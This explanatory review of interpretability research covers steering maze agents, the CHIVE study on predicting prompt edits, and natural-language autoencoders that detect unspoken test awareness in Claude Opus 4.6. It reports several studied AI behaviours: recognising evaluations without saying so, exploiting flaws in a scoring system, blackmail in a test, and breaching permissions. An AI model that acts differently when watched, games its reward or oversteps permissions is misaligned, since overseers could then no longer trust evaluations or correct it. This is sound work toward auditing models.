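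This test used 79 networks trained with the cheese anywhere on the grid. In these networks, one or two of the four main directions between mouse and cheese usually stood out, and which ones depended mostly on the starting weights. At the last layer tested, these directions needed more steering than the others in 76 per cent of networks. On average, the threshold was higher by 0.076 of the full difference between the two recordings. In the first layer, the result went slightly the other way.

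The two measurements disagreed later in training. By the end, the susceptibilities picked out a direction in only 2 of 97 networks, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. The directions that stood out earlier were still harder to steer away from, and the difference had grown to 0.127, so the internal asymmetry remained.

A separate experiment tested whether susceptibilities can identify states that matter for learning. In the first phase, a few states stood out. In these states, random moves up and left never reached the cheese. Removing them from training reduced the share of runs that reached the third phase from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. Removing their mirror images instead reduced it to 89.0 per cent.

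This is evidence about how the network learns. It also shows that an agent's internal structure could not be worked out from even a complete record of its responses, because networks with nearly the same policy can be organised differently.

### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Reading activations would be especially valuable if it could predict responses that nobody has measured. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Would this change your answer?*, using a system called CHIVE. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case by editing the prompt and sampling again.

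In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returned values from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", such mistakes appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently misled the model.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. An AI agent then read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

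Some of these agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in words, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in text, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something.

None of the three tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Results were similar with two other AI agents as the predictor, with more tool calls, and with better instructions. The false claims are somewhat noisier than the true ones. With 30 responses before and after an edit, a real change of 30 points would appear as 15 or less about one time in nine. This noise is unlikely to explain why all three tools failed.

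Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output influenced the predictions but misled the agent about as often as it helped. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but it almost never connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

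The agents could not alter the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have let them run something close to the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study therefore tests only reading, and its results are not evidence against edits such as those that redirected the maze agents.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

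The researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 random positions from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test in its text. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 per cent (2 of 50), and both of those conversations were about designing tests.

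No one can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed things that should affect that belief. The measure was generally higher in tests than in real use. In six evaluations, it rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the noise.

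The percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A response counts as aware if the description at any one of 50 positions mentions a test, so rare errors can inflate the percentages. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of responses would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, more responses openly mentioned the test than were counted as aware from the descriptions, probably because 50 positions cover little of a long response.

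Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred at several positions. They could check reliability only for statements about the model's input text, not for statements about its reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed Opus 4.6's behaviour by editing a description of one of its activations. They asked the model for an odd number but told it, in its background instructions, that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. However, the behaviour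 depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the descriptions, some agents discovered this objective without seeing the training data, but the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of resulting bad habits that agents found. Agents that could search the documents used to teach the model about the flaws did well without the descriptions, and adding them did not help.

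### Why both findings can hold

The CHIVE study and the Anthropic awareness study used the same kind of autoencoder, and three of the CHIVE study's four authors worked on both. Their results are compatible because the awareness study tested whether a network contains some information, while the CHIVE study tested whether a behaviour would change if the prompt were different.

Suppose that two language models each have an activation t, which is 1 when a task looks like a test and 0 otherwise. When t is 0, both models take a forbidden action with probability 0.5. In the first model, setting t to 1 lowers the logit for that action by 2.2, which reduces the probability to 0.1. In the second, no later layer uses t, so the probability stays at 0.5. A tool that reads t gives the same result for both models, but making the task look real changes only the first model's behaviour.

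The value of reading a network's internals also depends on what the text already shows. A tool that detects a model's unspoken suspicion adds information the text lacks. In the CHIVE study, however, the exchange already contained the likely causes, and the agent needed to know which of them mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of the behaviours they studied were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas safety audits often concern more elaborate behaviour that may have clearer internal signs.

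They nevertheless think this matters for audits. An audit may report that a model regarded a breach of its permissions as legitimate, but this is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead had it regarded the breach as illegitimate. That prediction is left unstated, and the model's activations are only suggestive evidence for it. The best check is to change the prompt or the activations and see what the model does.

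In a test of an agent's objective, an internal sign that the agent has recognised the test is a good reason to distrust the result, but it does not show that the agent would have acted differently elsewhere. Researchers can make the test more realistic and check whether the sign weakens and whether the behaviour changes with it.

### What an edit shows about an objective

If changing an activation makes the agent change course, that part of the network can affect its actions, but this doesn't show that it normally does, especially if the new value lies far outside the usual range. The maze agent followed an activation of 5.5 in a channel where the cheese normally produces about 0.6. Replacing activations with values from another ordinary maze is a less extreme test, and its measured effect was much smaller.

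Removing a signal from the network has the same weakness as hiding a cue in the observation, since the agent may use a different one instead. The CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after its main signal for them was removed.

Even a clear result may not identify an agent's objective, because changing what the agent believes can redirect it as effectively as changing what it wants. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, replacing "reward" with "penalty" probably changed what the model believed the rule was. Its tendency to follow the reward, which the experiment depends on, may have stayed the same.

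It can also be hard to tell what an activation represents. The delivery robot that values parcels and the one that values sensor readings might both have an activation that switches on when a parcel arrives. The sensor was always right in training, so ordinary recordings can't show whether this activation represents the parcel or the reading. Switching it on by hand would probably make either robot stop, so that wouldn't distinguish them either. Before labeling the activation, the experimenter would have to jam the sensor and see whether the activation follows the parcel or the reading.

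If the robot has separate activations for the reading and the parcel, an internal edit becomes more useful. The experimenter can switch on the activation for the reading, leave the one for the parcel off, and see whether the robot stops. The doorstep looks normal throughout, so the robot has less reason to recognise that it is being tested. But the edit may still produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the robot's response could then be as accidental as an Atari agent's response to an impossible frame.

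The best internal evidence of pursuit so far comes from edits that change an agent's destination but leave its ability to get there intact, because an agent that follows a fixed route has no destination to change. The Heist agent could still navigate after its target changed, and the maze agent often could. This suggests that one part of each network stores or marks a target and another part finds the way to it, although the edits to the maze agent worked well only in the region where the cheese used to be.

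A stored target may be only a step towards something else, and several rewards could lead the agent to store the same one. The Heist agent might seek the blue key because the key opens a lock or because the agent has learned to take blue keys first. The edits could not distinguish these explanations. With the locks removed, the agent still went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs, which suggests the second.
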